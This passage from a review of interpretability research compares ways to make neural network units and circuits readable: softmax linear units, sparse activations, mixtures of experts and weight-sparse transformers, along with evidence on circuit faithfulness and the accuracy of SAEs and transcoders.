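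They call the neurons "local" and the directions "distributed", and conclude that distributed representations are a better basis for interpretation. A localist could accept the result but reject the wording, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is not a local code in Page's sense, and the directions are meant to be local on the learned axes even though they are distributed over the units. The experiment therefore fits the old claim that a code is easier for people to interpret when each number has one meaning.

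The effect is modest, since people were right about three quarters of the time even with neurons. Colin and colleagues also call their task only a loose proxy for interpretability. A participant can see that some images belong together without being able to say what they have in common or why the network responds to them.

A neuron can also be informative without having a single meaning. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly a neuron's activity counts for or against each of many statements, such as that an image shows a 3. They interpret a group of neurons by adding up the underlying values. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Making the network give a particular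 wrong answer was harder and worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

### Softmax linear units

Researchers can also try to make a network's own units readable during training. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded class selectivity in image networks, accuracy fell. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, instead changed the function that the MLP units of a language model apply to their inputs:

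SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*).

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. If each input is multiplied by its share, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore loses little of its strength if it has its own unit, but most of it if it is spread over many units.

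By itself, this change made neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after the new function recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

To test readability, some of the researchers examined each of 660 neurons for a minute or two without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

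The normalization step may have restored performance by allowing superposition again. It rescales the layer's output as a whole, so a feature that the softmax has shrunk can become large again when no other feature dominates. One of the researchers checked this informally by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalization, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words.

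Elhage and colleagues concluded that their design had probably made some features easier to find and others harder. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can be monosemantic when strongly active and polysemantic otherwise. Someone who looked only at strong responses could therefore mistakenly believe they understood the whole layer. This risk is greatest when the design itself encourages clean strong responses.

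### Many neurons, few of them active

Setting weak activations to exactly zero is one way to keep them from carrying hidden features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active keep their output for each token. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons can be polysemantic even when only one is active at a time, but it is less necessary for features to share neurons in a layer this large.

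A language model's descriptions of 100 neurons in a sparse model, which limits how many neurons are active, correctly predicted whether a neuron would be active in a new text 86.6% of the time. The figure was 60.5% for neurons in a dense model, which has no such limit, that predicted text equally well. It was 66.7% for a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one, so the sparse model's extra neurons explain only part of the gain.

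To measure the cost, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity. If *M* is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream and *K* the number active at once, the loss was approximately

1.70 × *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> × *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>.

Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight raises this loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. But an ordinary dense model performed as well as the sparse one with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

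### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models are already sparse in a coarser way. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design mainly to save computation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that in toy models it also led to more monosemantic representations than a dense network with comparable loss did.

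*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons from one expert or one dense layer. If a single neuron is enough, it is close to a local code for that concept. Classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense layers, and the gap was largest when they could use only one neuron. A mixture-of-experts model that uses one billion parameters per token beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. The effect was weaker in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than in models that use a smaller share.

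But the test favours the experts in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so sending most instances of a concept elsewhere doesn't lower a neuron's score. They also kept the best result from all layers and experts, and a mixture of experts has many more candidates than a dense model.

Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to label hundreds of whole experts. They found that many experts specialize in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than a broad subject such as biology. A labelled expert is a readable part of the network, but it contains many neurons, so it is local only in the looser sense that Geiger and colleagues use.

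In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinear function. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than dense layers using the same amount of computation. Putting a nonlinear function back made the predictions worse.

Once the router has chosen the neurons and their strengths, such a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the router's choice fully determines what the layer does to a token. Schug compared these choices in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The choice for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the choice for a character's name resembled those for other names, but the closest matches for "wore" had no clear connection with it. A distributed code can thus be read by comparing whole patterns of chosen neurons. Schug found these readable patterns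 in the small model, but the good performance comes from the larger ones, so we don't yet know whether a large model can have both.

### Networks with few connections

These designs make units or groups of units easier to label, but Hinton and colleagues' worry about interactions remains, because a well-labelled neuron can still connect to thousands of other parts of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore made the connections sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Leo Gao explains in an informal note, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that sparse weights are a straightforward way to guarantee that the parts of a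 model have few interactions.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. One neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even here the circuit is only part of what they do.

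A circuit for nested lists provides a stronger test of understanding. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and this average determines whether it writes one closing bracket or two. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers used the way the circuit's parts interact to predict this failure on new inputs, which they could not have done from the parts' labels alone.

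These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Only some nodes had one meaning throughout the training data, and concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single connections automatically. They removed one weight at a time and found where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. To exclude very broad rules, they also required that a rule apply to no more than half of the text.

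| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on the original text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helped, but most of the remaining weights still had no short rule that worked reliably. For Pythia, rules seemed to explain about one weight in eight on the text that the language model had used to write the rules, but almost none of those explanations held up on new text.

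### Readable circuits that mislead

A small circuit can also misrepresent a model. In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on stories and mostly confirmed that sparse weights lead to smaller circuits. Drori then applied the same search method to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit that did this with more than 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

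In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and tested the successful circuits on sentences in which both names had the same gender. The circuits were small and looked readable, but many of them almost never chose the right pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time, so those circuits did not work the way it did.

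These results are evidence against the search method, but they leave open whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. Drori also set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The same concern applies to Korznikov and colleagues' finding that a median of 12 neurons in their sparse model was enough to reproduce a single prediction, such as "eat" at the end of a sentence about a hungry boy, because they also set all the other neurons to zero.

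### Paying in performance or in fidelity

The computation a readable network needs depends on whether researchers make its weights or its activity sparse. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest dense ones. Sparse activity takes much less computation, and mixtures of experts can even save some. But designs with sparse activity have mostly made it easier to say what the units stand for, while the best evidence that people can follow how units interact comes from weight-sparse models.

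A dictionary leaves the original model and its performance unchanged, but it may describe the model incorrectly. Reconstruction error measures only part of this problem, and in most language models nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues could measure more of it because their sparse model's MLP output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and gave each the correct number of features and limit on how many could be active.

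The SAE's normalized reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true direction and the closest direction in the dictionary was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for a dictionary of random directions. The transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, had an error of 1% and an average similarity of 0.709. Even with almost ideal settings, the SAE reconstructed the layer's activity well but failed to recover many of its neurons. The transcoder recovered them better, but still far from exactly.

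Researchers can avoid both drawbacks by studying the neurons of an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of dictionary features. The neurons are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, but they can be hard to label. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. A circuit of a dozen such neurons would be small but very hard for a person to understand.

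Gao and colleagues also tried to use a readable network to explain an existing dense one. They trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activation vectors between the two models at every layer. When they changed a sparse-model channel that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that helps predict a colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Researchers using this approach have to train an inefficient sparse model, and because the bridges are themselves a kind of SAE, they still have to check that what they find in the sparse model is true of the dense one.
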